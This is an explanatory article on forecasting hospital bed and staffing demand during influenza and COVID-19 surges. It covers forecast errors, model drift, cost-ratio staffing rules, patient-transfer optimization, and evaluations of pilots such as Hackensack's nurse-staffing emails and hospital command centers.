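The next season's forecast was very wide. On November 30, 2026, CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) predicted a likely increase in admissions, with between 10,900 and 41,400 in the week ending December 12. International Business Times Australia's *Flu Cases Surge Across US as CDC Data Shows Hospitalizations Jump* reported 13,682 in the week ending November 21, so the range ran from a drop of a fifth to a tripling. For a hospital with one in every thousand of the country's admissions and an average stay of five days, this means about 8 to 30 occupied beds. Such a wide range may well be justified after the previous winter's misses, but the manager still has to decide how many beds to staff. Local information that narrows the range, such as a count of influenza patients now in the emergency department, could help her more than a better national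 model.

### New York's ventilators in 2020

The best-known failed hospital forecast of the COVID-19 pandemic was an overestimate. On March 24, 2020, Governor Andrew Cuomo said that New York State needed 30,000 ventilators, and the state projected that it would need as many as 140,000 hospital beds at the peak. The number of COVID-19 patients in the state's hospitals peaked in mid-April at fewer than 19,000, with roughly 5,000 in intensive care. Few patients outside intensive care need a ventilator, so the number of ventilators in use was probably no more than about a sixth of the 30,000 forecast.

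Judging by these figures, the main error appears to have been in the number of patients, which the projection overstated about sevenfold. Every later step of the calculation carried that error forward. The assumed need per patient was not greatly overstated, since the forecast implied about one ventilator for every five hospital patients, and at the real peak about one patient in four was in intensive care.

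New York had ordered nonessential businesses to close on March 22, and nobody had good data on how much this would reduce infections. Early estimates of how many infected people would need hospital care were also uncertain, because limited testing had missed many mild cases. The final count of patients can't show how much each of these contributed to the gap between the forecast and the actual number.

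The state had good reason to prepare for more patients than it thought most likely, since a patient who needs a ventilator and doesn't get one will probably die. But ventilators were scarce nationally, and one held in New York for patients who never came was unavailable elsewhere. In April the state began lending some of its ventilators to other states. Presenting the high figure as the amount needed, without a lower figure beside it, made this trade-off harder to see.

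### How accuracy falls with distance

Lorenzen, Nielsen and colleagues (2021), in *Using machine learning for predicting intensive care unit resource use*, measured how quickly forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead. They used the records of 42,526 people in eastern Denmark who tested positive for the coronavirus. Their model estimated each person's chance of being in intensive care a given number of days later, and they added up these chances to forecast the total number of patients in intensive care.

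The reported result is R², the share of the variation in the daily totals that the forecasts accounted for. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

| Forecast | 5 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in intensive care | 0.928 | 0.756 |
| Patients on ventilators | 0.854 | 0.784 |

For forecasts one to 15 days ahead, the figure for intensive care ranged from 0.989 down to 0.334. At ten days, the model did about as well as a simple regression on recent patient totals, which used no individual records.

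The main limit was that the sum included only people who had already tested positive, while demand further ahead depends more on people who have not yet done so. The method is therefore much less useful to a regional planner deciding whether to open a field hospital in two weeks than to a bed manager planning for the weekend.

The model remained excellent at ranking patients by risk, even at horizons where its forecasts of the total were poor. At least 98% of the time, it gave a higher risk to a person who would be in intensive care on the target day than to one who would not. Vendors and researchers often report this ranking measure, known as the AUROC. A hospital that buys software to plan beds should also ask for the forecast error in beds.

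### When patients and practice change

Drift is a change in patients, disease or practice that makes a trained model less accurate. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied drift using eight years of emergency visits to one hospital near Perth, Australia. They trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict admission from what a triage nurse records on arrival. They then ran it on the visits from each quarter from 2018 to 2023, as if the hospital had been using it throughout.

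The model ranked patients slightly better in the later years than in the training data, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.860. But its calibration got worse, with the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the real admission rates growing from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. Its forecast of the day's admissions was off by an average of 7.4 beds. The hospital had about 208 emergency visits a day, so an error of 3.6 points in the average predicted probability is enough to cause a miss of that size.

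Retraining the model every six months reduced the error to 4.0 beds. Retraining every three months gave an error of 4.5 beds, but the difference could easily be chance. Even with retraining, the error grew over the six years. Each update used all the earlier data, so a recent change in patients had little weight beside years of older records. The forecasts were worst in the first quarter of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave. Even a hospital that updates its model twice a year may therefore have an outdated one in the first weeks of an outbreak.

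Retraining a model does not always improve its forecasts. In the Danish study, a model trained only on first-wave data predicted intensive-care numbers in later waves better than one that Lorenzen and colleagues retrained every month, with an R² of 0.851 against 0.756 at ten days. Retraining did improve the five-day forecasts of ventilator use, raising R² from 0.649 to 0.854.

Staff can sometimes detect drift before the next update. In the Perth data, the type of presenting complaint changed more than any other input, and a triage nurse sees such changes as they happen. To correct for them, somebody has to compare the forecast with actual admissions each day and notice when it is repeatedly too high or repeatedly too low.

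### When the latest numbers are wrong

Forecasts can start too low because hospitals report late and health agencies revise their counts for weeks. In early January 2026, the CDC's data showed 33,301 influenza admissions for the week ending December 27. In a later evaluation, the agency put admissions for that week, the peak of the season, above 40,000. Forecasts based on the first figure therefore started at least 17% too low.

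Data revisions can also make a model look better than it is. When Aygün and colleagues tested Google's system on COVID-19 admissions from the 2024–25 season, it scored 11% better on average than the CDC's ensemble. But they ran the test after the season with corrected data, while the ensemble's contributors had worked in real time with uncorrected numbers. Bracher and Funk (2026) reanalyzed the results in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* and attributed nearly all of the gain to this difference. The two forecasts scored the same where the last available count was later revised by no more than 1%, but Google's scored 31% better where the revision exceeded 25%.

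This problem does not affect Google's first place for influenza in 2025–26, because the company submitted its forecasts in real time. Bracher and Funk add that a revised version of the system led the real-time rankings for all three diseases in a follow-up study. They advise researchers to test forecasts in real time or, if they can't, to reconstruct exactly which data were available on each date. A hospital can require a vendor whose evidence comes from old records to do the same.

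A nowcast can help with late data by estimating what the latest count will be once all the reports are in. The German forecasters added nowcasts to their models, and they generally worked well. But reporting patterns changed over the Christmas break, and some of the nowcasts were too high in early January. Hospital staff have an advantage because they can count their own influenza patients the same day, without waiting for the national system.

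### Small numbers in one hospital

Chance has a larger relative effect on small counts. Suppose a state averages 400 influenza admissions a week and one of its hospitals averages 4. If patients fall ill independently, the state will usually have between 361 and 439, within about 10% of the average. The hospital will usually have between 1 and 8. These ranges apply even if the forecaster knows both averages exactly, so a better model cannot narrow them. Because influenza spreads from person to person, the real ranges are wider.

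A forecast that is accurate for a state can therefore be wrong by half or more for a small hospital. The hospital can often cope with the error, because four unexpected patients may fit into free beds, but one unexpected admission may fill a small intensive-care unit. Neighboring hospitals can reduce the problem by sharing a reserve of beds or nurses, since their combined demand is easier to predict than demand at any one of them.

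### Forecasts that change what happens

Some forecasts turn out wrong because people act on them. Suppose a model predicts that a hospital with 45 beds for influenza patients will have 60 of them on Friday. The manager arranges for a neighboring hospital to take ten patients and sends five home early with visits from a nurse. On Friday the hospital has 45 influenza inpatients. The forecast looks too high by 15, although it may have been right about how many there would have been if she had done nothing.

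If the developers retrain the model on these records, the error can carry over into later forecasts, because the model will associate the same warning signs with 45 patients. The next time those signs appear, it may predict 45, the manager may see no reason to act, and 60 patients may come. The developers can prevent this by recording what the hospital did, or by forecasting how many people will arrive needing a bed, because transfers and early discharges do not affect that number.

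Public forecasts can change the number of infections they predict. If an alarming projection leads a government to close schools or people to stay at home, fewer patients will come to hospitals. This may explain part of New York's overestimate. It can also be used to excuse a bad model, since nobody can observe the outbreak that would have occurred without the response. Forecasters can make this explanation testable by stating in advance how they assume people will behave, as the CPAS developers did when they asked users to choose a future level of mobility. If mobility then follows the chosen path and the forecast is still wrong, the public's response is no longer a good explanation for the error.

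### Do staff predict better than models?

In *Man vs. machine* (2020), Lucini, dos Reis and colleagues gave four emergency physicians in Porto Alegre, Brazil, the notes from 230 patients' first assessments and asked them to predict which patients had needed a bed. An algorithm trained on data from 8,800 other patients did the same task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the two less experienced physicians scored 0.82, the algorithm 0.80 and the two most experienced physicians 0.76. None of the differences was statistically significant.

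In 14 cases the algorithm was right and all the physicians were wrong, and in 19 cases all the physicians were right and the algorithm was wrong. Combining their judgments could in principle have avoided some of these errors, but only with a way to tell which judgment to trust in each case. The physicians worked from text alone, away from the emergency department. This removed one of their main advantages, seeing the patient, but also spared them the time pressure and interruptions of a real shift.

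A much larger comparison took place at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York in September and October 2024. At the end of triage, 574 nurses predicted whether their patients, more than 46,000 in total, would be admitted. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model 85.4%, according to Digital Health Insights' *AI outperforms nurses at predicting ER admissions in Mount Sinai study* (2025). Of the patients who were admitted, the nurses identified 64.8% and the model 70.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not improve it.

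This is the most direct evidence so far on whether adding a person's prediction to a model's improves the forecast, and for this task it did not. The researchers suggested that a yes-or-no answer might not have captured the nurses' reasoning. A nurse who thinks one patient has a 55% chance of admission and another has a 95% chance says yes to both, but a forecast of total beds depends on that difference. The model also used the triage notes, so its inputs already included some of what the nurses had noticed.

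The researchers ran the predictions in the background, so the results do not show whether either would have led to better decisions about beds. Each prediction also concerned only the patient in front of the nurse, so she had no chance to use other knowledge that matters in an outbreak, such as a nursing home's warning that ten sick residents are on their way.

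## How does a forecast become a recommendation?

At Mount Sinai the model predicted admissions more accurately than the nurses did, but even perfect probabilities would not determine how many beds to open. That also depends on how bad it is to have one bed too few compared with one too many. A forecast doesn't include that comparison, so developers whose software recommends an action have either asked the hospital for it or made it themselves.

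### The cost-ratio rule

Let $C_u$ be the harm from being one bed short and $C_o$ the harm from having one bed too many. The harm need not be financial. A missing bed may leave a patient in the emergency department overnight, and an idle one may mean that a nurse gave up a day off for nothing.

Suppose a manager has planned for $n$ beds and is considering one more. If demand $D$ turns out to be greater than $n$, the extra bed prevents a shortage. Otherwise it stands idle. It is worth opening as long as

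$$C_u \times P(D > n) > C_o \times P(D \le n)$$

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this is the same as

$$P(D \le n) < \frac{C_u}{C_u + C_o}$$

The manager should therefore keep adding beds until the chance of having enough reaches $C_u/(C_u+C_o)$. Economists call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must order the day's papers before knowing how many will sell.

The same forecast can lead to different recommendations, depending on how much worse a missing bed is than an idle one. For the five emergency patients whose admission probabilities added up to 2.4, two beds are enough with probability 0.546, three with probability 0.902 and four with probability 0.994. If a missing bed is three times as bad as an idle one, the manager needs at least a 3/4 probability of having enough beds, so she opens three. If it is ten times as bad, she needs at least 10/11, or about 0.909. Three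 beds fall just short of that, so she opens four.

| Beds opened | Expected missing beds | Expected idle beds | Total cost if a missing bed is 3 times as bad | Total cost if it is 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 1.83 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 |

The total costs are in units of one idle bed. Three beds are best for any ratio between about 1.2 and 9.2, so the manager doesn't need to know the exact ratio. The choice also matters little near the ratio where the recommendation changes. At a ratio of ten, opening three beds instead of the recommended four raises the expected cost only from 1.67 to 1.75.

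The recommendation still depends on the forecast. If the five patients might share a severe infection, the advice changes from three beds to four once the ratio reaches about four. A manager who puts the ratio at five should then open one more bed than she would for five unrelated patients.

The rule assumes that every missing bed does the same harm as any other, and that every idle bed wastes the same amount. In practice, the first few extra beds may come from an empty ward and the next few from canceled surgery. The rule also treats demand as a single number for the period, although patients arrive unevenly within a shift. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014) reports simulations in which the simple rule provided too few staff when staffing was cheap and the average arrival rate was fairly certain. Nurses scheduled weeks ahead cost less than nurses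 called in at short notice, but the forecast is better closer to the shift. Columbia Business School describes a two-stage rule by Hu, Chan and Dong that balances the lower cost against the better forecast, with estimated savings of 10 to 15% of emergency department staffing costs.

### Who sets the ratio, and how can staff see it?

A developer who asks managers for the ratio has to word the question carefully, because two managers could both answer "ten times as bad" and need different numbers of beds. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, derive the same rule from the cost $C$ of providing a unit, whether or not anyone uses it, and the loss $L$ from each unmet need. Their required probability is $1 - C/L$. If a manager judges an unmet need to be ten times as bad as the cost of providing a bed, the required probability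 is 0.90, and three beds are enough for the five patients. If she judges a missing bed to be ten times as bad as an idle one, she needs four.

Researchers often choose the ratio without asking a hospital. *Learning When to Restart* (2025), which tests ordering methods on nursing and COVID-19 data, sets the required probability at 0.7, which treats a shortage as about 2.3 times as bad as a surplus. The figure comes from a 2018 study by Kolker, who found values of 0.67, 0.73 and 0.76 in different examples of healthcare staffing. *A Nurse Staffing and Scheduling Problem with Bounded Flexibility and Demand Uncertainty* (2025) measures understaffing by the cost of outsourcing the work and overstaffing by the cost of canceling shifts. That is reasonable while outside nurses are available. In an outbreak, when every hospital in the region wants them, a shortage can leave patients without care, and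 the cost of outsourcing doesn't account for that harm.

The best people to set the ratio are hospital leaders who answer both for patients without a bed and for patients whose operations they postpone. They should set it with nurses and surgeons before a surge, because a bed manager has no time during one to weigh one group against the other. The bed manager still needs a way to change the ratio when the losses change, for example when an idle ward fills. Deciding whose losses to count is partly a question of fairness. Gerding and colleagues also warn that some preferences are difficult or even impossible to express as a numerical loss.

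Staff can work out the ratio behind a recommendation even if the software doesn't display it. A hospital that prepares for the median of a forecast treats a missing bed and an idle bed as equally bad. One that prepares for the top of a 95% interval covers demand with probability 0.975, so it treats a missing bed as 39 times as bad as an idle one. If software recommends four beds for the five patients, its ratio is between 9 and 158. A supervisor who thinks a ratio of five is about right can see that she disagrees with the software's ratio, not its forecast. Hospitals that record overrides would learn more from them if staff noted whether they had rejected the ratio or the forecast.

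### Sharing supplies and moving patients

A regional planner with a fixed number of ventilators has a different problem, because every ventilator sent to one hospital is unavailable to the others. To minimize the expected total shortage, the planner should give each hospital the same probability of having enough. If one had an 80% chance and another a 60% chance, moving a ventilator from the first to the second would reduce the expected shortage. Because the total is fixed, the ratio of $C_u$ to $C_o$ does not affect the allocation, but the method still relies on the judgement that an unmet need counts equally wherever it occurs.

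Gerding and colleagues used this rule to test forecasts of COVID-19 admissions from the winter of 2021–22, with a hypothetical 15,000 units of a resource to divide among the states. For January 3, 2022, the model with the second-best weighted interval score produced the third-worst allocation of the ten models. The best allocation came from a model that predicted too few admissions overall but was better at predicting which states would need more than others. Over 13 weeks, the main ensemble was the only forecast that did better than dividing the supply by population.

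Planners can also move patients between hospitals. Parker, Sawczuk and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Resource and Demand Redistribution for Healthcare Systems Under Stress from COVID-19*, use optimization to calculate how many patients each hospital should send to each other hospital each day. The goal is to minimize overflow, which is the number of patients above a hospital's capacity, added up over all hospitals and days. Hospitals can send only patients who have just arrived, and only to hospitals within a set distance. A transferred patient counts at both hospitals on the day of the move because both have to use resources on that patient.

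The researchers applied this approach to 75 New Jersey hospitals from April 5 to June 15, 2020. Without transfers, overflow came to 33,406 patient-days, although the state always had enough beds in total. The basic model cut overflow to 3,800 patient-days with 4,298 transfers. A more practical version, whose transfers never caused or worsened overflow at any hospital, left 3,930 patient-days with 3,932 transfers. It also reduced the most patients moved between two hospitals in one day from 55 to 19.

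These results are a best case because the model used admission estimates reconstructed from past data and assumed a central authority that every hospital obeyed. When the researchers distinguished intensive-care beds from ward beds, the practical version cut intensive-care overflow by 76% but ward overflow by only 22%.

The practical version also contains a value judgement. To discourage unnecessary moves, it adds a penalty of 0.01 for each transfer, so 100 transfers count as much as one patient spending one day above capacity. Parker and colleagues chose small penalties because these made the plans easier to carry out. A hospital worried about the danger of moving sick patients might choose a much larger penalty.

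Such weights are easy to mistake for measurements. In *Optimizing Hospital Capacity During Pandemics*, Tabatabaee, El Baz and colleagues (2026) gave transfers to four simulated hospitals relative costs of 10, 15, 20 and 25. They reported a total relocation cost of $8,705, which is the sum of the number of patients sent to each hospital multiplied by that hospital's weight. The dollar sign makes the total look like a measured cost, although the researchers chose the weights themselves.

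### The Johns Hopkins dashboard

*An Interactive Decision-Support Dashboard for Optimal Hospital Capacity Management* (Parker, Martínez and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the transfer model adapted for the five hospitals of the Johns Hopkins Health System. Each hospital had six capacity levels for COVID-19 patients, from baseline to crisis. Moving up a level was slow and expensive, and it took resources from other patients. The dashboard recommended a level for each hospital on each day and a number of transfers between each pair of hospitals.

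Its simpler version chooses the plan that minimizes

$$\sum_{h,t,l} w^{(1)}_{h,l}\,u_{h,t,l} + \sum_{h,g,t} w^{(2)}_{h,g}\,s_{h,g,t}$$

Here $u_{h,t,l}$ is 1 if hospital $h$ is at level $l$ on day $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $s_{h,g,t}$ is the number of patients sent from hospital $h$ to hospital $g$ that day. The weights $w$ represent the burden of each level and each transfer. Every plan must also give each hospital at least as many beds as forecast patients.

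Users could change 20 settings. They could limit daily transfers for each hospital or for the whole system, set the share of a hospital's beds that was usable, and raise or lower the burden of adding capacity at a particular hospital. They could also choose whether to minimize the total burden, minimize surge capacity or spread patients evenly, and whether to use an optimistic, moderate or pessimistic forecast. Because the simpler version always provides enough beds for the forecast it receives, choosing the pessimistic forecast has much the same effect as raising the penalty for a missing bed.

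The recommendations depended heavily on the model's settings. In an example from December 15, 2021, to February 15, 2022, the plan under the default settings included about 32 transfers of intensive-care patients out of Bayview, the second-largest of the five hospitals. A tighter limit reduced this to about ten, but Bayview then needed surge capacity for part of the period. When the developers penalized capacity more heavily at Bayview and less heavily at the largest hospital, the plan put all the surge capacity at the largest hospital.

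From November 2020 to February 2021, the engineers revised the dashboard with analysts from the hospital's command center and took comments from administrators and clinicians. The first version assumed that adding beds was equally burdensome at every hospital. After staff objected, the engineers let users set the burden for each hospital. They added the transfer limits because administrators preferred opening beds to moving patients.

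Administrators seldom touched the settings. Two analysts were the main users, opening the dashboard several times a week and running the model about 2.8 times per visit. They presented the results at weekly meetings of more than 50 people, including the health system's president. This spared the administrators from using a complicated tool, but they could question the weights only if the analysts presented them. The developers report more than 500 visits, so there is good evidence that the hospitals used the dashboard. There is no evidence yet on whether it improved their decisions, and the developers say that quantitative measures of its impact would still be valuable.

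### From patients' risks to nurses on duty

A framework published in October 2026 goes from individual patients to a staffing request. Yang, Feelders and Siebes (2026), in *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions*, start with an existing model that estimates each intensive-care patient's chance of needing drugs to raise blood pressure within 24 hours. They smooth these risks over six hours and raise each to the power 1.2, which shrinks small risks proportionally more than large ones. The sum of the adjusted risks is the expected demand $\mu$. The staffing target is

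$$D = \lceil \mu + 1.28\,\sigma \rceil$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of demand and the brackets mean rounding up. The software compares the target with the number of nurses already due on duty in two hours and requests the difference. Each nurse it requests works for eight hours.

Yang and colleagues assume that a shortage is far worse than overstaffing. A margin of 1.28 standard deviations would normally cover demand about 90% of the time, which implies that a missing nurse is nine times as bad as an idle one. But shrinking the risks removes much of this caution. Suppose 30 patients each have an accurate and independent risk of 20%. Shrinking the risks lowers the target from nine nurses to seven, which covers demand only 76% of the time. Seven is the right number only if a missing nurse is at most about three times as bad as an idle one. A head nurse who knew only about the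 1.28 margin would think the plan more cautious than it is.

The researchers compared the framework with other policies in simulated 24-hour periods, using records of past patients from MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database. They report the average hours of missing and idle nursing time. The last three columns show the combined totals at different cost ratios, with the lowest total in bold.

| Policy | Missing nurse-hours | Idle nurse-hours | Total at 2 to 1 | Total at 10 to 1 | Total at 20 to 1 |
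|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for expected demand | 22.9 | 26.4 | **72** | 255 | 484 |
| Proposed framework | 16.6 | 46.3 | 80 | **212** | 378 |
| Expected demand plus a margin, risks not shrunk | 14.8 | 72.4 | 102 | 220 | **368** |
| React to actual demand | 14.4 | 120.6 | 149 | 265 | 409 |

The framework is the best of the four only if a missing nurse-hour is about 3 to 14 times as bad as an idle one. The researchers consider shortages far worse than idle time, but a unit that agreed and put the ratio at 20 would do better with the simpler margin.

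The results also depend on calibration. When the researchers cut all the predicted risks by 30%, the average shortage rose from 16.6 to 30.3 nurse-hours. Raising the risks by 30% reduced the shortage to 14.5 nurse-hours, at a higher staffing cost. This matters in an outbreak because a new disease may make patients deteriorate more often than the model predicts.

All the patient data came from past records, and the surge test used an artificial sequence of demand. In the part of that test shown in the paper, the framework left 24 nurse-hours of shortage, compared with 35 for the policy that reacted to actual demand. The experiments treated nurses as interchangeable and ignored how sick each patient was. No unit had used the framework to staff its shifts, so evidence on what managers do with staffing advice has to come from live trials such as the pilot at Hackensack in New Jersey.

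### A forecast, several scenarios or one action

Developers can give managers a forecast alone, several scenarios or one recommended action. A forecast alone lets a manager who knows the downsides of each option compare them herself, which suits a hospital where those downsides change from day to day. But she has to weigh them in her head, and two managers on successive nights may weigh them differently without noticing.

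People can also misread the forecast itself. According to *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), summaries of many forecasts, such as an average with a range, can lead viewers to think the outcome is more certain than it is. Displays of the separate forecasts convey the spread better, but viewers have to infer the most likely outcome. In a survey of COVID-19 graphics, *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021), 29 of 48 forecast displays showed prediction intervals, 14 compared models or scenarios, and 5 described the uncertainty only in words.

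Even a chart's scale can affect how people interpret a forecast. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, showed 2,549 people the same mortality data in 34 different forms. Plotting the deaths cumulatively consistently affected how people perceived the risk. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and bed managers who read such charts daily may be harder to sway.

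Scenarios work best when the main uncertainty is something no model can predict well, such as whether a government will close schools. They also help managers find a plan that works in several futures, which is how the Johns Hopkins analysts used them. But scenarios usually come without probabilities. If a hospital needs 40 beds in the moderate scenario and 60 in the pessimistic one, managers can't apply the cost-ratio rule until someone judges how likely the pessimistic one is. A manager who puts that chance at one in three will prepare very differently from one who puts it at one in fifty.

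A single recommended action is quickest to use and applies the same costs on every shift, which makes it attractive for frequent decisions under time pressure, like those on Iowa's transfer line. But it doesn't show the second-best option or the ratio of those costs, so the person approving it can't tell a clear choice from a near tie and has less to check the recommendation against. At Johns Hopkins, administrators cared more about the projected effects of a decision than about its details, and they preferred simple charts to detailed ones.

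Software could show the value judgement behind a recommendation without losing much speed. For the five patients, it could display "Open three beds. Chance of running short: 10%. Open four if a missing bed is more than nine times as bad as an idle one." If a bed manager has just heard that the only nurse available for a fourth bed is finishing a double shift, she would then know that this affects the comparison between a missing bed and an idle one.

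## What happened when hospitals gave staff the advice?

In a pilot in the summer of 2022, the adult emergency department at Hackensack University Medical Center in New Jersey emailed its nursing leaders each day to recommend how many nurses to have on duty the next day. The leaders then reported whether they had followed the advice and, if not, why. Their reports make the pilot unusually informative. *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

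### How the Hackensack pilot worked

The department sees about 90,000 patients a year and makes its staffing decisions in two steps. Leaders set a base schedule six weeks ahead, and one day ahead they can offer incentive pay to bring in extra nurses, called surge nurses. The researchers built a forecast for each step. The early forecast used little more than the day of the week and the time of day, while the later one added current information such as the number of patients in the department and the weather forecast. The later forecast was only slightly more accurate, with an average error of 12.1% compared with 13.4%. More complex machine-learning models did no better than a simple regression at the later step.

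The researchers ran a three-week trial to get leaders used to the emails, then stopped sending them for a 57-day control period from May 2 to June 27. In the 69-day experiment that followed, leaders received an email before noon each day with a forecast of the next day's arrivals, a recommended number of nurses and links for reporting what they did. The recommendation was never lower than the number of nurses already scheduled, so it could call for more nurses but not for sending any home.

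| Average | Control period | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 244.8 | 249.0 |
| Base nurses on duty | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Surge nurses on duty | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Hours from arrival to evaluation | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Hours in the department | 9.55 | 9.14 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 0.10% | 0.11% |

After adjusting for arrivals, waiting times and other differences between the periods, Hu and colleagues estimated that staffing cost $162 less per hour during the experiment, or about $1.4 million a year. The wait for evaluation rose by 3.6 minutes, the only statistically significant change in patient flow. Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers teach, announced the saving and "stable wait times".

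Leaders seldom carried out the advice in full. On average, the department had 3.5 fewer nurses on duty than the software recommended. For the shift that began at 7 a.m., leaders reported that they followed the recommendation on 12 of the 69 days (17.4%) and could not find enough nurses on 28 days (40.6%). They also often reported calling in more nurses than recommended because they expected more patients.

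### Did the advice save the money?

Hu and colleagues attribute the saving to a better match between nurses and patients, but their staffing figures suggest it could have come from having fewer nurses on duty. The department averaged 18.6 nurses during the experiment, down from 21.1 in the control period, when leaders received no emails. At about $65 per nurse-hour, that drop of 2.5 nurses would account for the whole saving. Staffing during the experiment averaged 3.5 nurses below the recommendation, so the recommendation must have averaged about 22.1. Following it completely would have required about one more nurse at any given time than in the control period, and staffing would probably have cost more.

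The department's nursing staff also fell, from 60 at the start of the control period to 53 at the start of the experiment, and the number with more than five years' experience fell from 18 to 13. This decline may have caused much of the saving, since a department that can't fill its shifts pays less in wages, although the researchers present the saving as an achievement despite the decline. Travel nurses, whom hospitals hire on temporary contracts, also worked a smaller share of the hours. The study had no comparison department, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the emails from these changes.

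The best evidence for their explanation is a comparison of the number of patients in the department each hour with the number its nurses could care for at four patients each. The average squared gap between the two fell by 34%. The emails may have helped leaders put scarce nurses on the busiest days, even when they couldn't reach the recommended number. A count of how often leaders followed the advice would miss that benefit. But the gap would also shrink if the department used to have more nurses than this standard required and then ran with fewer. Sending the emails on randomly chosen days could help tell these explanations apart.

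The estimated harm from falling short of the advice is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues report that each nurse below the recommended level added two minutes to a patient's wait. But they held the number of nurses on duty constant, so they were comparing shifts with the same staff and different recommendations. The software recommends more nurses when it predicts more patients, so some of the two minutes may reflect busier shifts. Combining their estimates for the shortfall and for surge nurses on duty suggests that having one fewer surge nurse, with the same recommendation, added a little under one minute to the wait.

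The one-day-ahead forecast seems to have changed the plan very little. The researchers' base schedule called for an average of about 21.6 nurses at any time, and the later forecast raised that by only about half a nurse. Base nurses filled 11.1 of those places, so surge nurses mostly filled gaps that leaders could have foreseen six weeks earlier. A more accurate forecast would not have filled those gaps. Hu and colleagues suggest raising the incentive pay for short-notice shifts, because the hospital paid the same rate however late it asked. The pilot ran from spring to late summer, when patient numbers were steady. In an influenza surge, when nurses are scarcer and some are ill themselves, leaders would probably meet the recommendation even less often.

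### England's emergency-demand tool

England's National Health Service (NHS) offers its hospitals a tool that forecasts emergency demand, and managers decide how to respond. According to Understanding Patient Data, a British group that explains how health services use patient records, the tool forecasts the next three weeks from past demand, the season, the weather and public holidays. It breaks the forecasts down by age, so a hospital can plan children's beds separately. NHS England built the tool with Faculty, a private AI company, and staff from nine pilot hospital trusts. Its predictions were about twice as accurate as those of a baseline model.

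In December 2025, during a winter of record influenza cases, the tool had 170 active users a month across 50 organizations, according to the UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*. That is three or four people per organization, which may be enough if they write the staff schedules. Every hospital trust in England could use the tool, and Understanding Patient Data had earlier counted 123 with access, so many trusts were probably not using it. The government said that patients "could be seen quicker" and that hospital managers had praised the tool, but its figures cover only how many people use it, not waiting times or staffing.

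The accuracy figure doesn't show what the forecast adds either, because it compares the tool with another model. Without the tool, a hospital would rely on an experienced planner, who also knows that the first week of January is busy. To measure the forecast's effect on her plans, evaluators would need to record the schedule she intended before seeing the forecast and what she then changed. They could also compare waits at hospitals that adopted the tool early with waits at late adopters. Early adopters may be better managed to begin with, so the comparison would be more convincing if the NHS had chosen the order of adoption at random.

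### Command centers

A command center puts bed managers and other coordinators in one room with live data from the whole hospital and sometimes predictions. *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems*, a review of the research, found favorable early results in a handful of studies but called the literature sparse. The hospitals themselves reported many of the most striking figures.

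University Health in San Antonio reported that within nine months of adopting predictive software, it had shortened the average stay by more than half a day, increased discharges by 16%, and halved the time that admitted patients waited in the emergency department. Becker's Hospital Review took these before-and-after figures from a webinar about the software, which LeanTaaS sells. The hospital had also started holding earlier staff meetings and coordinating its departments more closely, so the figures do not show how much the predictions contributed.

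One of the hospital's directors said that discharge forecasts usually fell within about five patients of the actual number and that "most days we actually exceed what was predicted." Staff used the predictions to track their discharge targets. If they work harder to discharge patients when they fall behind the prediction, the forecast will look accurate even if it would have been too high without their effort. This may be good management, but it makes the forecast's accuracy hard to judge.

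King Faisal Specialist Hospital in Riyadh (2026) announced that the median time admitted emergency patients waited for a bed had fallen from more than 13 hours in 2023 to 3.2 hours by mid-2025, while daily emergency visits had risen by about 8.5% since 2022. The hospital credited its command center, whose staff had made more than 300,000 interventions. The announcement, from October 2026, also said the center had extended its demand forecast from 12 to 24 hours, but the longer forecast cannot explain an improvement that happened more than a year earlier. The 12-hour forecast may have helped, but the hospital's figures are for the center as a whole.

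Bradford Royal Infirmary in England opened an artificial intelligence command center in late 2019. The vendor, GE HealthCare, reports in its case study *Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS FT Command Centre* that the hospital trust rose from 119th to fifth of 140 on the national standard for emergency care. *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024), a publicly funded evaluation that used a hospital in nearby Huddersfield for comparison, found no conclusive effect on patient flow. The evaluation can't rule out a real benefit, because COVID-19 disrupted every hospital months after the center opened and the Huddersfield hospital later copied parts of it.

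Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety*, compared deaths among emergency admissions. Between the first half of 2018 and the summer of 2021, the average weekly death rate fell from 1.5% to 1.1% at Bradford and from 3.3% to 2.9% at the comparison hospitals. Without that comparison, the command center might have been credited with an improvement that also happened elsewhere. When the researchers separated the technology from the wider program of changes at Bradford, they found no effect on deaths, readmissions or infections after surgery.

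Readmissions within 72 hours did improve at Bradford relative to the comparison hospitals, but mostly because the comparison hospitals' rate roughly doubled in May 2019, seven months before the center was fully active. That jump could have come from a change in how those hospitals recorded readmissions or from a real change in care.

Staff at Bradford nevertheless told Johnson and colleagues that the center had helped them manage the pandemic, and that the benefits came more from how they had adapted to the technology than from the technology itself. The records on the screens were often incomplete or out of date, and sometimes conflicted with what ward staff reported, so people in the center checked several systems before acting. These checks added to what the software provided, although the researchers could not measure how much they helped patients. Some ward staff felt watched and feared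 unwelcome interventions from the center.

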